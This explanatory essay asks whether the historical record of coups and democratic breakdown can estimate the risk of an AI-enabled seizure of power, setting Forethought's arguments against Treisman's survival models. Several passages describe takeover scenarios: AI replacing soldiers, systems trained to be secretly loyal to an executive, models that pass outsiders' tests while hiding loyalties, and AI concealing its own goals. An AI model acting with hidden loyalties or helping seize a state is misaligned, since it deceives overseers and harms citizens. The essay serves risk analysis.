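# Can the history of coups and democratic breakdown tell us how likely an AI-enabled seizure of power is?

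## What the historical record contains and what it is asked to predict

Political scientists have spent decades compiling datasets on how governments rise and fall. The longest go back to around 1800, cover most of the world's countries, and show whether each country was a democracy in each year. These datasets, together with lists of seizures of power, make up the historical record ("the record") of coups, self-coups, executive aggrandizement and democratic breakdown. Researchers mostly use it to study which democracies are fragile and why. A newer question is how likely one person or a small group is to take over a state with the help of artificial intelligence. The record contains no such event, so anyone estimating this from history has to decide what past seizures of power can show about a new kind.

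### How democracies end

A coup is an illegal attempt by people inside the state, usually soldiers, to remove the head of government. In September 1973, Chile's armed forces overthrew the elected president, Salvador Allende, and General Augusto Pinochet took power.

In a self-coup, a leader already in office illegally seizes extra powers. Kais Saïed, elected president of Tunisia in 2019, suspended parliament in 2021 and went on to rule by decree.

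Executive aggrandizement is slower. An elected leader weakens the checks on his own power step by step, often by legal means. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent case in El Salvador. The constitution barred presidents from immediate re-election, but a Congress controlled by President Nayib Bukele's party replaced Supreme Court judges, and Bukele won a second term in 2024. A year later Congress abolished presidential term limits. *The Crisis of American Democracy in Historical Context* (Lieberman and Mettler, 2023) lists aggrandizement among four known threats to American democracy, along with polarization, economic inequality and conflict over who belongs to the political community.

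These categories can be hard to tell apart. In Panama in 1951, President Arias abolished the constitution, dissolved the national assembly and suspended Supreme Court justices, and the National Guard then removed him. Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, classifies this as a takeover by the incumbent because the president acted first. Treisman lists Italy in 1922, the year Mussolini came to power, in both categories because his sources disagree.

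Treisman, a political scientist, sorted 195 democratic breakdowns by who ended up with power. He counted a breakdown as a coup if armed or security forces helped remove an elected government by violence or the threat of it, and as an incumbent takeover if an elected leader undermined democracy, mostly by abolishing or manipulating elections. Incumbent takeovers include both self-coups and aggrandizement. In data starting in the early 1800s, coups account for 44 percent of breakdowns, incumbent takeovers for 49 percent, and foreign invasions for the rest. In a second series starting in 1972, coups account for 23 percent and incumbent takeovers for 76 percent. Treisman attributes the shift to a steep fall in the number of coups. By his figures, incumbents have not been ending democracies at a historically unusual rate.

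In an AI-enabled power seizure, a person or small group takes illegitimate control of a state with decisive help from AI systems. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organization that studies the arrival of advanced AI, treats heads of state, military officials and the leaders of top AI projects as most likely to attempt one. A head of state might, for instance, replace soldiers with robots that obey only him. The report's scenarios assume AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. In April 2025, Forethought described such AI as far beyond existing systems.

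Such a seizure could take the form of a coup, a self-coup or a long aggrandizement, because the definition specifies only the means. Many breakdowns in the data, however, are slow declines in the fairness of elections, which are very different from what Forethought has in mind. Some of Forethought's scenarios would also never appear in a count of fallen democracies, because the target could be an autocracy. And a company executive who took over a state would have no obvious place in Treisman's scheme, whose only outsiders are soldiers, the winners of civil wars and foreign invaders.

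### From past cases to a probability

A forecaster can estimate the chance of a new event by choosing a set of past cases to compare it with, called a reference class, and counting how often the outcome occurred in that set. That frequency is the base rate. Different reference classes, such as "all democracies since 1900" and "rich presidential democracies", will give different base rates, and philosophers have long argued about how to choose between them.

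Because a democracy can break down in any year, the useful base rate is annual. This rate, called the hazard, is the probability that a democracy that exists at the start of a year breaks down during that year. In a made-up example, a reference class contains 2,000 country-years, each of which is one year in the life of one democracy, and 20 of them ended in breakdown. The hazard is 20 divided by 2,000, or 1 percent.

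Getting from there to a longer period takes one step. A democracy with hazard h survives a given year with probability 1 − h. It survives n years in a row with probability (1 − h)^n. The probability that it falls at some point in those n years is therefore

1 − (1 − h)^n.

If the probability of a breakdown is 1 percent each year, the probability of one within thirty years is 1 − (0.99)^30, or about 26 percent. Multiplying 1 percent by thirty gives 30 percent, which is too high, but this approximation is close when the product is small.

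The formula assumes a constant hazard. If the hazard changes, the survival probabilities for each year must be multiplied together, and a single bad decade can dominate the result. Treisman fitted survival models, which estimate how long something lasts, and in them a country's hazard varies with its income, economic growth, years of democratic experience, past breakdowns and several other traits. The estimate for Chile in 1972 is 0.11. A country that stayed at that level would have a roughly even chance of democratic breakdown within six years.

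The hazard from seizures of power is also the product of two factors, the attempt rate (how often someone tries) and the success rate (how often a try succeeds). If someone tries once every fifty years on average and a quarter of tries succeed, the hazard is 2 percent times 25 percent, or half a percent a year. Separating the factors matters because AI could raise one without the other, since more people might try or the same few might succeed more often.

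The two factors also require different data. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne list both successful and failed coups from 1950 to 2010. Failed aggrandizement is much harder to count. The closest data come from Nord and colleagues, who date episodes of autocratization, meaning any substantial decline in a country's level of democracy, whatever the level before and after. Among the countries now recovering from such a decline, they name five, including Brazil and Poland, that turned around before democracy broke down. A dataset of breakdowns alone would record Brazil under Jair Bolsonaro, whom a court later convicted of an attempted coup, only as a democracy that survived.

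### Which countries count as democracies

All of these numbers depend on where one draws the line between democracies and other regimes, and the four codings Treisman uses draw it in different places.

Polity, an academic project, scores countries every year from −10 (hereditary monarchy) to +10 (consolidated democracy) on components that include political competition and constraints on the executive. Countries that score 6 or more count as democracies. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg, pools the judgments of more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts and sorts countries into closed autocracies, electoral autocracies, electoral democracies and liberal democracies. An electoral democracy has free and fair multiparty elections and satisfactory levels of suffrage, freedom of expression and freedom of association. A liberal democracy also has courts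 and a legislature that constrain the executive, and it protects civil liberties and equality before the law.

Freedom House, an American non-governmental organization, has rated political rights and civil liberties since 1972 and labels countries free, partly free or not free. Researchers often treat "free" as a stand-in for democracy, although Freedom House does not set out to measure democracy itself. The Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy rates countries by whether they meet a series of electoral conditions. Treisman sets the cutoff for democracy on this index at level 6, competitive elections in which virtually all adults may vote.

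| Coding | Line for "democracy" | Share of countries above the line | Breakdowns, 2000–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polity | Score of 6 or more | 61% (2018) | 22 |
| V-Dem | Electoral or liberal democracy | 52% (2020) | 40 |
| Freedom House | "Free" | 42% (2020) | 22 |
| Lexical Index | Competitive elections, near-universal suffrage | 66% (2019) | 31 |

In Treisman's figures, the codings correlate fairly well across countries and years, but V-Dem's cutoff for democracy yields almost twice as many breakdowns as Polity's over the same nineteen years, so the base rate depends on which one is used. V-Dem's count of democracies is also uncertain. Nord and colleagues put it at 87 for the end of 2025, but say the true number could be anywhere from 74 to 95 because some countries are so close to the cutoff.

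A democracy's age can depend heavily on the standard used to code it. By Treisman's count, as of 2018 the United States had been a democracy for 218 years under Polity's standard, 98 under V-Dem's electoral standard, which he applies from the point when women had the vote, and 50 under V-Dem's liberal standard. The choice of standard can therefore affect which countries are classed as consolidated democracies, meaning those that observers judge unlikely to revert to autocracy, because researchers often identify them by age and wealth.

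Whether American democracy has already broken down also depends on how democracy is defined and scored. The Polity team cut the country's score to 5 for 2020, one point below their threshold for democracy. Treisman rejects that decision as inconsistent with the team's past practice, since they gave the United States a perfect 10 throughout the era of legal segregation in the South. Nord and colleagues classify the country as dropping from liberal to electoral democracy in 2025, which is a breakdown only if electoral democracies are not counted as democracies.

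Expert judgments of democratic breakdown may also be biased. Treisman (2024), in *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety*, sides with the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng, who hold that objective evidence, such as how well leaders entrench themselves in office, points to much less backsliding than many people perceive. If they are right, some of the recent breakdowns in the expert codings reflect the coders' pessimism.

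### What "history cannot inform this" can mean

People who object to using the record for AI often say that history cannot inform the question. Three separate claims hide in that sentence.

One position is that the historical record carries no information about the likelihood of an AI-enabled seizure of power. Anyone who holds it would have to keep the same estimate even after learning that coups had been ten times as common as the datasets show. They also couldn't treat the record as grounds for either reassurance or alarm. For example, they couldn't argue that the record understates the risk because it contains nothing like advanced AI, since that argument assumes the record bears some relation to the risk.

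Another possibility is that the historical record is informative but biased in a known direction. If advanced AI could only make seizures of power easier, and nothing else had changed, the historical rate would be a lower bound on the true rate. Three familiar problems make it hard to show which way the bias runs.

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that lasted. A researcher who studied only today's old democracies would find that all of them had survived every crisis. Endogeneity means that the outcome, or a hidden third factor, affects the supposed cause. Treisman's example is public support for democracy. It may help democracies survive, but surviving democracies also tend to build it. Non-stationarity means that the process producing the events changes over time, so past frequencies stop applying. The decline in coups is one instance, and AI might cause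 another. Treisman acknowledges that his forecasts hold only "if current trends and mechanisms persist."

The remaining claim is that the record is too imprecise to use. Even if it is right on average, the range of estimates might be too wide to inform any decision. Treisman's estimates of the American hazard run from 0.0000002 a year on the Lexical Index (for a fall below level 4, a lower threshold than the one in the table) to 0.006 on Freedom House's threshold. Over thirty years at a constant hazard, the probability ranges from practically zero to about 17 percent; his estimate on Polity's threshold, 0.0004 a year, comes to about 1 percent. A rough order of magnitude is enough to decide whether the danger deserves any attention, but probably not to decide whether a particular safeguard is worth adopting. More cases would narrow the range but would not correct a bias.

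The people who think the record understates the risk are mainly those who study advanced AI, including Forethought, and they expect it to free would-be dictators from their dependence on human supporters. Those who think the record makes an AI-enabled coup implausible rely on political scientists who work with large datasets. *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (Treisman 2023), for example, calls the probability of an American breakdown "extremely low", but it is about democratic breakdown in general and does not extend the claim to AI. Forecasters who work from base rates tend to treat the record as a starting point to be corrected. Similarly, an article on the political science site Good Authority offers its breakdown estimates as "a useful baseline" to be taken with a grain of salt.

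## The view that the record understates the risk

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* for Forethought, put no probability on such a coup in the report. They argue about why seizures of power have been rare in some countries and whether the reason will last. Put together, their claims make an argument with four steps:

1. Everyone who seized a state in the past needed many other people to cooperate.
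2. Rich, established democracies were safe largely because too many of those people would have refused.
3. Advanced AI could do those people's work.
4. So the frequency of seizures while leaders needed people sets no upper limit on the frequency once they don't.

### How many people a seizure takes

Armed force, government and production have always depended on large numbers of people, and Forethought argues that this spreads power even in a dictatorship. A dictator needs soldiers who shoot, officials who carry out orders and workers who turn up.

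But a coup can succeed with few active helpers. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, a 2014 book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. On Singh's account, soldiers in a crisis mostly want to avoid killing one another and to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to make every unit believe that the others have already joined the coup. They capture a radio station and announce victory, or they call the senior commanders into one room, tell them that everyone has agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could win this way even if most of the other soldiers preferred the old government, because those soldiers don't know what the others think.

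Plotters need active help from a few people and inaction from nearly everyone else. They can often take power this way, but they can't always keep it. Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where dissatisfaction after a military coup spread so widely that the soldiers eventually handed government back to a more democratic regime.

The need for soldiers would also explain why Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that used its own weapons to overthrow its government. Manufacturers need soldiers to operate their weapons, those soldiers are committed to the rule of law, and several rival firms would have to collude. The closest precedent he offers is an American fruit company that arranged a military coup in a poor country, but the company still needed an army. He expects autonomous weapons to remove the need for soldiers, and thinks the market for the most advanced AI may shrink to between one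 and three companies.

### Why rich democracies have been safe

Forethought cites more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Few took place in stable democracies, and coups tend to happen in countries that mix democratic and autocratic institutions. Forethought explains this pattern by pointing to people who refuse to cooperate. Soldiers often decline to take part in coups, employees expose their companies' misconduct, and in 1973 senior Justice Department officials refused President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. On AXRP, Davidson describes American soldiers as loyal to the Constitution and confident that their colleagues are too, which makes it very hard for a president to get their help in breaking the law.

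The evidence for this explanation is thinner than the evidence for the pattern. A plotter who expects soldiers to refuse won't try, so a country where the threat of refusal deters every plotter will have no coups and no refusals. In a dataset, it will look the same as a country where nobody wants to seize power. Treisman's models link a democracy's risk of breakdown to its income and its years of democratic experience, which is consistent with both possibilities.

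The difference matters a great deal if AI makes seizing power easier. Suppose that in some rich democracy someone tries to seize power once every two hundred years and one try in ten succeeds. The risk of a successful seizure is then 0.05 percent a year. Now suppose that obedient AI systems raise the success rate to one in two. If attempts were rare because few people want to rule unlawfully, the risk rises to 0.25 percent. If attempts were rare because would-be plotters expected to fail, better odds will lead more of them to try. At one attempt every forty years, the risk would be 1.25 percent, twenty-five times the original. Forethought leans towards the second explanation because it suspects that many people in a position to seize power are opportunists who would act only if they saw a clear chance. This is also one of its reasons for hope, since safeguards that remove the chance might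 prevent most attempts.

Refusal to cooperate has protected democracies unevenly. Davidson thinks history shows mature democracies to be robust against military coups and much less robust against leaders already in office, and he cites Venezuela and Hungary. A leader who weakens checks step by step asks legislators to pass a bill and gives his supporters an ideology that justifies it, and he rarely has to ask anyone to fire on a crowd. In many past cases, enough people cooperated. Here Davidson makes a more modest claim about AI, that a leader whose officials are machines can be more brazen because he has no coalition to hold together.

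### Whether AI could take those people's place

In an interview with the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, Davidson distinguishes AI that assists people from AI that replaces them. The Cognitive Revolution reposted the interview as *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. As long as AI only helps soldiers and officials do their jobs, a leader still depends on their willingness to do them, but he no longer does once machines can do the whole job. Strikes and protests also lose their force, because the machines can replace the strikers.

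Forethought's case that AI will be able to replace people rests partly on estimates of scale and cost. If AI systems used computing power as efficiently as the human brain by 2030, a leading company could run millions or billions of copies, each working almost five times as many hours a year as a person. For physical work, Forethought borrows a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. These figures suggest that replacing people would be affordable if the systems were good enough, but they don't show whether the systems will be. In April 2025, Forethought noted broad disagreement about when AI would surpass human experts and reported that many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years.

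Replacement may not have to be complete. Davidson thinks a plotter could succeed if 10 percent of a country's military AI secretly obeyed him and the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. In Singh's account, too, a plotter succeeds when others stand aside, but he has to bluff them into it.

Davidson is less sure that anyone could arrange it in secret. He expects armed forces to run hundreds of different AI systems on hundreds of kinds of equipment, with contractors and security staff looking for flaws and foreign interference. A company might find it too hard to gain hidden control over all these systems.

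A weaker version of the argument applies to less capable AI. Davidson believes existing systems could already help a government with surveillance and online censorship, and so worsen the familiar kind of democratic backsliding. This claim doesn't depend on a break with the past, because the record already contains backsliding of this kind.

### Democracy as a product of its conditions

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, makes a related argument from a much longer stretch of history in his 2021 essay *Is Democracy a Fad?* States have existed for thousands of years, and nearly all of them were autocracies for nearly all of that time. Widespread democracy is at most about two centuries old and spread alongside industrialization. Garfinkel argues that democracy may depend on conditions that technology can remove, such as the value of ordinary people's labour, which gives the powerful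 a reason to make concessions to them. If automation destroys that value, the last two centuries could prove to be an exception.

Forethought draws a parallel with the resource curse, in which governments that live off oil or minerals depend less on taxing their citizens and often become less accountable to them. A government that could raise most of its revenue by taxing a few AI companies might lose its economic reason to keep citizens prosperous, and citizens would lose some of their power to resist a seizure.

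Norway is a counterexample. It was already an established democracy when drillers struck oil off its coast in 1969, and it has remained one. A democracy may therefore outlive some of the conditions that helped to create it. But oil money never replaced Norway's soldiers, officials or most of its workers, so the case tests only part of what worries Garfinkel and Forethought. Garfinkel's argument also bears more on how common democracy will be in a century than on whether someone seizes a particular state in the next decade or two.

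### Davidson's ten percent

In an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Davidson guessed that the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States in the next thirty years is about 10 percent. He would put the risk of a coup at around 2 percent if he ignored AI and went only by existing political trends. He declined to give a number for the next five years, but said he would see no risk over that period if AI couldn't speed up its own development by automating AI research.

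He gave three reasons for the gap between 2 and 10. He expects AI to keep improving quickly, sees no interest in Washington in regulating AI companies, and thinks the country is doing a poor job of constraining a president who is expanding his own powers.

Davidson claims that AI raises the risk roughly fivefold, from 2 percent over thirty years to 10 percent. If the risk is the same every year, that is an increase from about 0.07 percent a year to about 0.35 percent. His 2 percent is close to the 1 percent over thirty years that follows from Treisman's estimate on Polity's threshold. Even the 10 percent is lower than the 17 percent that follows from Treisman's estimate on Freedom House's threshold, but that threshold counts any fall below "free", a much milder event than one person taking control of the state.

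Davidson, however, expects a dangerous period while AI is becoming powerful, followed by a safer one, rather than a constant hazard. If the whole 10 percent risk fell within five years, the hazard in those years would be about 2 percent a year.

On AXRP he gave the same 10 percent estimate, with no time span, called it "very made up", and explained how he reached it. He thinks it fairly likely that a very small number of companies will build superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, that those companies or a government that takes charge of them will control it, and that company leaders will use it to increase their influence at least a little. He thinks Elon Musk already uses AI this way by adjusting the chatbot Grok to promote political views Musk likes.

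Davidson is more doubtful about two further steps. A key executive would have to do something egregious, such as training AI systems to be secretly loyal to him, before anyone put checks in place. The plan would then have to work. Davidson gives each step about a 40 percent chance, which makes 16 percent for both. For the total to be 10 percent, the "fairly likely" developments would need a joint probability of about 60 percent. He added that the total should perhaps be higher, because a company and a head of state are separate routes to a coup. If each route had a 10 percent chance and they were independent, the total would be 19 percent.

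Davidson's calculation uses no base rate. He multiplies his guesses at the probability of each step in a scenario, and the result is very sensitive to those guesses. Putting each doubtful step at 25 percent would give about 4 percent, and putting each at 60 percent would give about 22 percent. Someone who already accepts the scenario can use the figure as a summary of Davidson's beliefs, but it doesn't measure how far the record understates the risk, because he didn't start from the record and correct it.

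### Whether novelty pushes the estimate up

Even if AI removes the need for cooperation, it doesn't follow that the risk is higher than history suggests. Call the hazard under the old conditions h₁ and the hazard once machines can replace people h₂, and let q be the probability that this change has already happened in a given year. The hazard for that year is

(1 − q) × h₁ + q × h₂.

The record is evidence about h₁. Suppose q is one half and h₁ is 0.0004, Treisman's estimate for the United States using Polity's threshold. If h₂ is 0.02, the overall hazard is 0.0102, about twenty-five times the historical figure. If h₂ is zero, the overall hazard is 0.0002, half the historical figure. The novelty of the situation widens the range in both directions but is no reason to prefer either value.

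A statistical reply is that uncertainty alone can raise the estimate. A probability can't fall below zero, and the risk for a rich democracy is already close to zero, so the true figure could be much further above the estimate than below it. If someone starts at 0.04 percent and then decides that the truth is equally likely to be ten times higher or ten times lower, their new estimate is the average of 0.4 percent and 0.004 percent, or about 0.2 percent. That is five times the starting figure, even though nobody has given them a reason to think that AI favours plotters.

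The arithmetic is right, but the same argument would apply to any new technology. A forecaster could have used it to multiply the estimate by five when radio arrived, and again for military aircraft and the internet. The result also depends on treating 0.04 percent as the middle of the range. Someone who treats it as the average should keep that average and conclude that the most likely values are lower.

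To raise the estimate, the argument also needs the premise that AI helps people who seize power more than it helps people who resist. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Davidson why others wouldn't use powerful AI to stop the seizure. Davidson answered that they couldn't keep up if the plotters had much better AI. Even if everyone had equally good AI, he argued, a head of state could use his political power to decide whom the government's robots obey. His opponents couldn't install their own software on machines the government controls, and their AI's advice would carry no legal authority. Davidson accepted that this advantage shrinks where human employees still do the work, because they can use AI tools they choose themselves.

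The advantage comes from deciding how AI is deployed, and in principle a lawful government can use it just as well. On The Cognitive Revolution, Davidson himself says he thinks a coup could become impossible unless most people wanted it, if the AI systems that run the army and the civil service obeyed the law and reported suspicious orders. Dependence on human cooperation has weakened defenders too. In Singh's account, a government can fall because loyal soldiers hear a false claim on the radio and assume that everyone else has switched sides. Machines that wouldn't stand aside because of a broadcast would remove that weakness. On Davidson's own view, h₂ could be well below h₁.

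Whether AI raises or lowers the risk then depends mostly on what instructions governments and companies give these systems in the first years of deployment. Forethought expects pressure for AI to follow the law, especially in the armed forces, and doesn't think AI will be blindly loyal to leaders by default. But it worries that leaders have the incentive and often the authority to demand loyalty, and that a war or an emergency would weaken scrutiny. It is also hard to specify what a law-abiding AI should do when courts and presidents disagree about the law.

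These reasons are plausible, and the premise they support is largely a political forecast about whether leaders will capture institutions that are supposed to be neutral. The record contains a lot of evidence on that question, and cases like Bukele's El Salvador are some evidence for Forethought's side. But people who hold this view then can't dismiss the record, because they need it to support the premise that leads them to conclude it understates the risk.

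### Would anyone try?

Filan raised another objection about secret loyalties. An executive who manages to train an AI system to hide its real loyalty has learned that AI systems can do this, and should wonder whether the system is also hiding something from him. Even a 5 percent chance of handing the country to an AI with its own goals might be too much for someone who already lives comfortably. If so, the attempt rate would stay low even after a seizure became technically possible.

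Davidson wasn't convinced. He argued that a company could train a system to pass outsiders' tests while keeping its own, more sophisticated tests secret, which would give it good grounds to trust the system. He also argued that a company already willing to sell the system widely would have accepted most of the danger. He conceded that a plotter would have to push AI into the armed forces faster than they otherwise would, and that a company worried about losing control of its AI would hesitate to do that.

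Fear of AI-enabled coups could also raise the attempt rate. A leader who believes that his rivals might use AI to seize power has a reason to put his own allies in charge of the leading AI companies first, which would concentrate control in the way Forethought warns against. Forethought hopes for the opposite reaction, arguing that even powerful people have an interest in making sure nobody can seize power, because nobody knows who will be in a position to do so. That reasoning works best early on, because a leader who already controls the best systems has little doubt about who would win.

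## The view that the record makes an AI-enabled coup implausible

Rich democracies have very rarely fallen, and political scientists have tried to measure how rarely. Anyone who thinks an AI-enabled coup is implausible in a country like the United States can start from this evidence.

### Wealth and survival

Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, classified every regime in 135 countries between about 1950 and 1990 as a democracy or a dictatorship. They recorded how often each kind ended at different levels of income per person, in 1985 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. At incomes below $1,000, one democracy in eight broke down each year, which gives an expected life of eight years. The rate was 5.7 percent between $1,001 and $2,000, and it kept falling as income rose.

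The richest democracy to break down was Argentina in 1975, with an income of $6,055 per person. Thirty-two democracies spent a total of 736 years above that level and none of them fell, while 39 of the 69 poorer ones did. Above $7,000, democracy also survived all 107 country-years in which income stagnated or fell.

Przeworski and Limongi also tested whether wealth produces democracy, and found little evidence that it does. Dictatorships lasted for years in places as rich as Singapore and East Germany, and there was no level of income at which they reliably ended. Democracies seem to appear for many reasons, and wealth then helps them survive.

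Their explanation is about what people stand to gain from a fight. Political groups can accept the share of national income that democracy gives them, or they can fight for a dictatorship that gives the winner everything. In a rich country, taking everything adds less to the winner's well-being, and the country takes longer to rebuild what the fight destroys. In simplified form, a group keeps to democracy as long as

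V(share) ≥ w × V(everything) − C,

where V is the value the group puts on an income, w is its chance of winning and C is the cost of fighting. Wealth brings V(share) closer to V(everything) and raises C. Przeworski and Limongi offer this as an intuitive story and not as a proof. They also checked whether income merely stands in for education. More schooling did help democracies survive, but the effect of income remained and was much stronger.

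Democracies have since broken down at incomes above the $6,055 line. By Treisman's figures, and on at least one of the codings he uses, this happened in Turkey at about $19,000, in Malaysia at $22,000 and in Hungary at $26,000. Those amounts are in 2011 prices, and Argentina's $6,055 comes to roughly $13,000 after adjusting for American inflation. Kaufman (2025), in *Democratic Resilience in the United States*, puts the line at $35,966 in 2025 money, which would keep Hungary below it, but he treats the original figure as 1975 dollars. Starting from 1985 dollars gives about $18,000, and Hungary's $25,703 is well above that. The United States, at $89,678, is far above either version and far richer than any democracy that has become an autocracy.

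### The estimated risk for the United States

Treisman brings more than income into his estimates. His survival models use a Weibull distribution, which allows the hazard to rise or fall steadily as a democracy ages. The hazard of a democracy of age t is

h(t) = k × t^(k−1) × exp(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …).

The x's are traits of the country, such as its income, and the data determine k and the b's. Each trait multiplies the hazard by a fixed factor. In the Polity data, which cover 3,656 country-years, each past breakdown multiplies the hazard by about 4.4. Doubling a country's income cuts the hazard by about a third, and each extra percentage point of economic growth cuts it by 8 percent. Longer experience of democracy also goes with a lower hazard. Presidential systems and high inequality make no reliable difference.

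Treisman also ran the models separately for coups and for takeovers by elected leaders. Davidson thinks mature democracies are much less robust against leaders already in office than against soldiers, so it matters whether wealth protects against both. It seems to in the Polity data, where doubling income is associated with roughly 40 percent less risk of a coup and a third less risk of a takeover by an elected leader. The Freedom House estimates are in the same direction but too imprecise to confirm this.

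In a 2021 draft, Treisman estimates the hazard of democratic breakdown in the United States at 0.0004 a year on Polity's threshold, or one breakdown in 2,500 years. On V-Dem's threshold the estimate is 0.0007, which implies a risk of about 2 percent over thirty years. The Lexical Index estimate, 0.0000002, is too low to take literally. In that model the factor for democratic experience is about 0.00000000000005, against 0.078 in the Polity model, and a number that extreme probably results from a near-perfect pattern in the model's sample. Treisman warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously. His 2023 published article reaches the same conclusion as the draft.

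He then compares the United States in 2018 with two democracies that commentators often cite. On the Polity data, Germany in 1932 was 115 times more likely to stop being a democracy, and Chile in 1972 was 234 times more likely. By this measure, the safest democracy ever to fail was Greece in 1949, and its hazard of 0.0021 was nearly five times the American one. Treisman also calculates that the US economy would have to shrink by about 62 percent in a year to raise the country to Chile's level of risk.

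The ratios depend on the model. Dropping the variables that made no significant difference lowers Germany's hazard to 62 times the American one and Chile's to 154 times. Treisman's earlier article on Good Authority, with data up to 2016, gave 78 for Germany and 203 for Chile. All of these versions show a wide gap between the United States and the democracies that fell, but they also put Germany's hazard in 1932 at about 5 percent or less, one year before its democracy collapsed. A country with a low hazard can still fall, since the model implies only that few such countries do.

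### Testing the model on later breakdowns

To test whether earlier data could predict later breakdowns, Treisman fitted simpler models to data ending in 1999, using only income and state capacity (how effectively a government can administer the country). He then used the models to calculate each democracy's hazard of breakdown in each year from 2000 to 2018, and added up the hazards to get the predicted number of breakdowns.

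| Coding | Predicted breakdowns, 2000–2018 | Observed | Accuracy of ranking (0.5 = guessing, 1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polity | 22 | 22 | 0.76 |
| V-Dem | 19 | 40 | 0.78 |
| Freedom House | 24 | 22 | 0.82 |
| Lexical Index | 30 | 31 | 0.82 |

The last column shows how often the model gave a higher hazard to a case that ended in breakdown than to one that didn't. Three of the four predicted totals are very close to the recorded ones, but V-Dem's experts recorded more than twice as many breakdowns as the model predicted. When Treisman added growth and several measures of democratic fragility, the V-Dem prediction rose to 46, but the Polity and Lexical Index models then predicted too many breakdowns. No single set of variables fits all four codings, and it is easier to find one that fits after seeing the results.

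In another test, Treisman used data up to 2018 to list the twenty electoral democracies and the twenty liberal democracies most at risk. His lists included four of the seven electoral democracies that V-Dem recorded as failing in 2019 and 2020, and all four of the liberal democracies that lost that status. A much more complex machine-learning model, which used about 450 variables, identified three of the seven and three of the four.

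These are good results for such a simple model, but they mostly show that it can identify fragile democracies. They are much weaker evidence of how safe the safest ones are. Suppose 25 countries resemble the United States. Over nineteen years, we would expect about 0.2 breakdowns among them at an annual hazard of 1 in 2,500, and about one at 1 in 500. Seeing none would be unsurprising at either rate.

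In Treisman's data, the richest country to drop from liberal to electoral democracy was Poland in 2016, with an income of $25,000 per person. If Nord and colleagues are right that the United States made the same drop in 2025, it did so at more than twice that income. The drop is much milder than the end of democracy, but a democracy's wealth and age were supposed to make it very unlikely. *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026), an essay in the Journal of Democracy, argues that older, more historical theories of democratic stability would have pointed to the danger in the United States.

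### Warning signs and vivid scenarios

Treisman doubts that falling public support for democracy or politicians' declining respect for unwritten rules is a good predictor of democratic breakdown, though many people who worry about American democracy point to one or the other. He reanalysed a study by Christopher Claassen that combined answers to 52 survey questions about democracy from 1988 to 2017. Falling support preceded democratic decline in electoral democracies, but the estimated effect in liberal democracies was practically zero.

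The best evidence Treisman found on leaders' attitudes comes from a study of twenty Latin American countries by Scott Mainwaring and Aníbal Pérez-Liñán. Between 1945 and 2005, democracies there broke down more often when powerful political actors opposed democracy. But the result disappears without Argentina and Uruguay. Before each breakdown in those two countries, one of the main actors was a radical military that preferred dictatorship. Treisman finds this reassuring about the West, where military leaders have stayed out of politics, but adds: "Were that to change, it would, indeed, be reason to worry."

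Treisman has also suggested why people might overrate the danger. They tend to judge an event likely if they can easily picture it, and a coup is easier to picture than an ordinary session of parliament. They also treat common warning signs as strong evidence of danger. People with throat cancer often have a persistent cough, but most people with a persistent cough don't have throat cancer. Similarly, spineless politicians helped Hitler into power, but such politicians are common and dictators like him are not. In 1984 the French writer Jean-François Revel warned that democracy might soon disappear from the West, but over the next ten years the number of democracies rose by 35.

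A sceptic could say that Forethought's detailed, dramatic scenarios make an AI-enabled coup feel more likely without showing how often such things happen. That is a fair warning about scenarios in general. But Treisman offers these biases as hypotheses and presents no evidence that they cause today's fears. Relying on what comes easily to mind could also lead people to underrate a kind of event that nobody has ever seen.

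### Populists and strong institutions

Averages over all democracies might hide a special danger from populist leaders, who appeal directly to a mass of unorganized followers and resent anything that limits their power. In *Populism's Threat to Democracy*, Weyland (2020) studied populist governments in Europe and Latin America and concluded that such leaders destroy democracy only when two conditions coincide.

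One condition is weak institutions. Institutions may be weak because a leader can easily change them by legal means, as Viktor Orbán did in Hungary, or because powerful people can break or replace the rules without being punished. The other condition is an opportunity to win overwhelming support. A leader may win such support by solving a severe crisis that began before he took office, or by handing out the proceeds of an oil or gas boom.

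Democracy ended under six of the thirty populist leaders Weyland examined, in Venezuela, Bolivia, Ecuador, Peru, Hungary and Turkey. His later *Why Democracy Survives Populism* extended the count to forty governments between 1985 and 2020, seven of which led to authoritarian rule. About one in six is a high rate for something as serious as the end of democracy, so Weyland's reassurance about the United States depends on his two conditions and not on the rate.

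Weyland finds that the United States had neither weak institutions nor an opening for a populist to win overwhelming support. Changing the Constitution takes supermajorities in both houses of Congress and the approval of three-quarters of the states. Donald Trump took office in 2017 without a severe crisis to solve or a windfall to spend. Hugo Chávez in Venezuela and Alberto Fujimori in Peru had the backing of 70 to 80 percent of the public, while Trump never reached 50 percent. *Why US Democracy Trumps Populism* (Weyland 2021) treats Trump's defeat in 2020 as support for this theory.

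Weyland wrote that article in reply to two other political scientists, Matias López and Juan Luna, who thought he had ignored the conditions in which institutions operate. They wanted to include economic inequality, ethnic divisions and traditional values, all of which they thought made the United States more vulnerable. They also suspected endogeneity, because a country's troubled political history may itself have weakened its institutions. Weyland answered that he had scored each country's institutions before the populist was elected and that none of the weaknesses he counted came from an earlier breakdown. He also pointed out that López and Luna had left out economic development, the social condition with the strongest evidence behind it.

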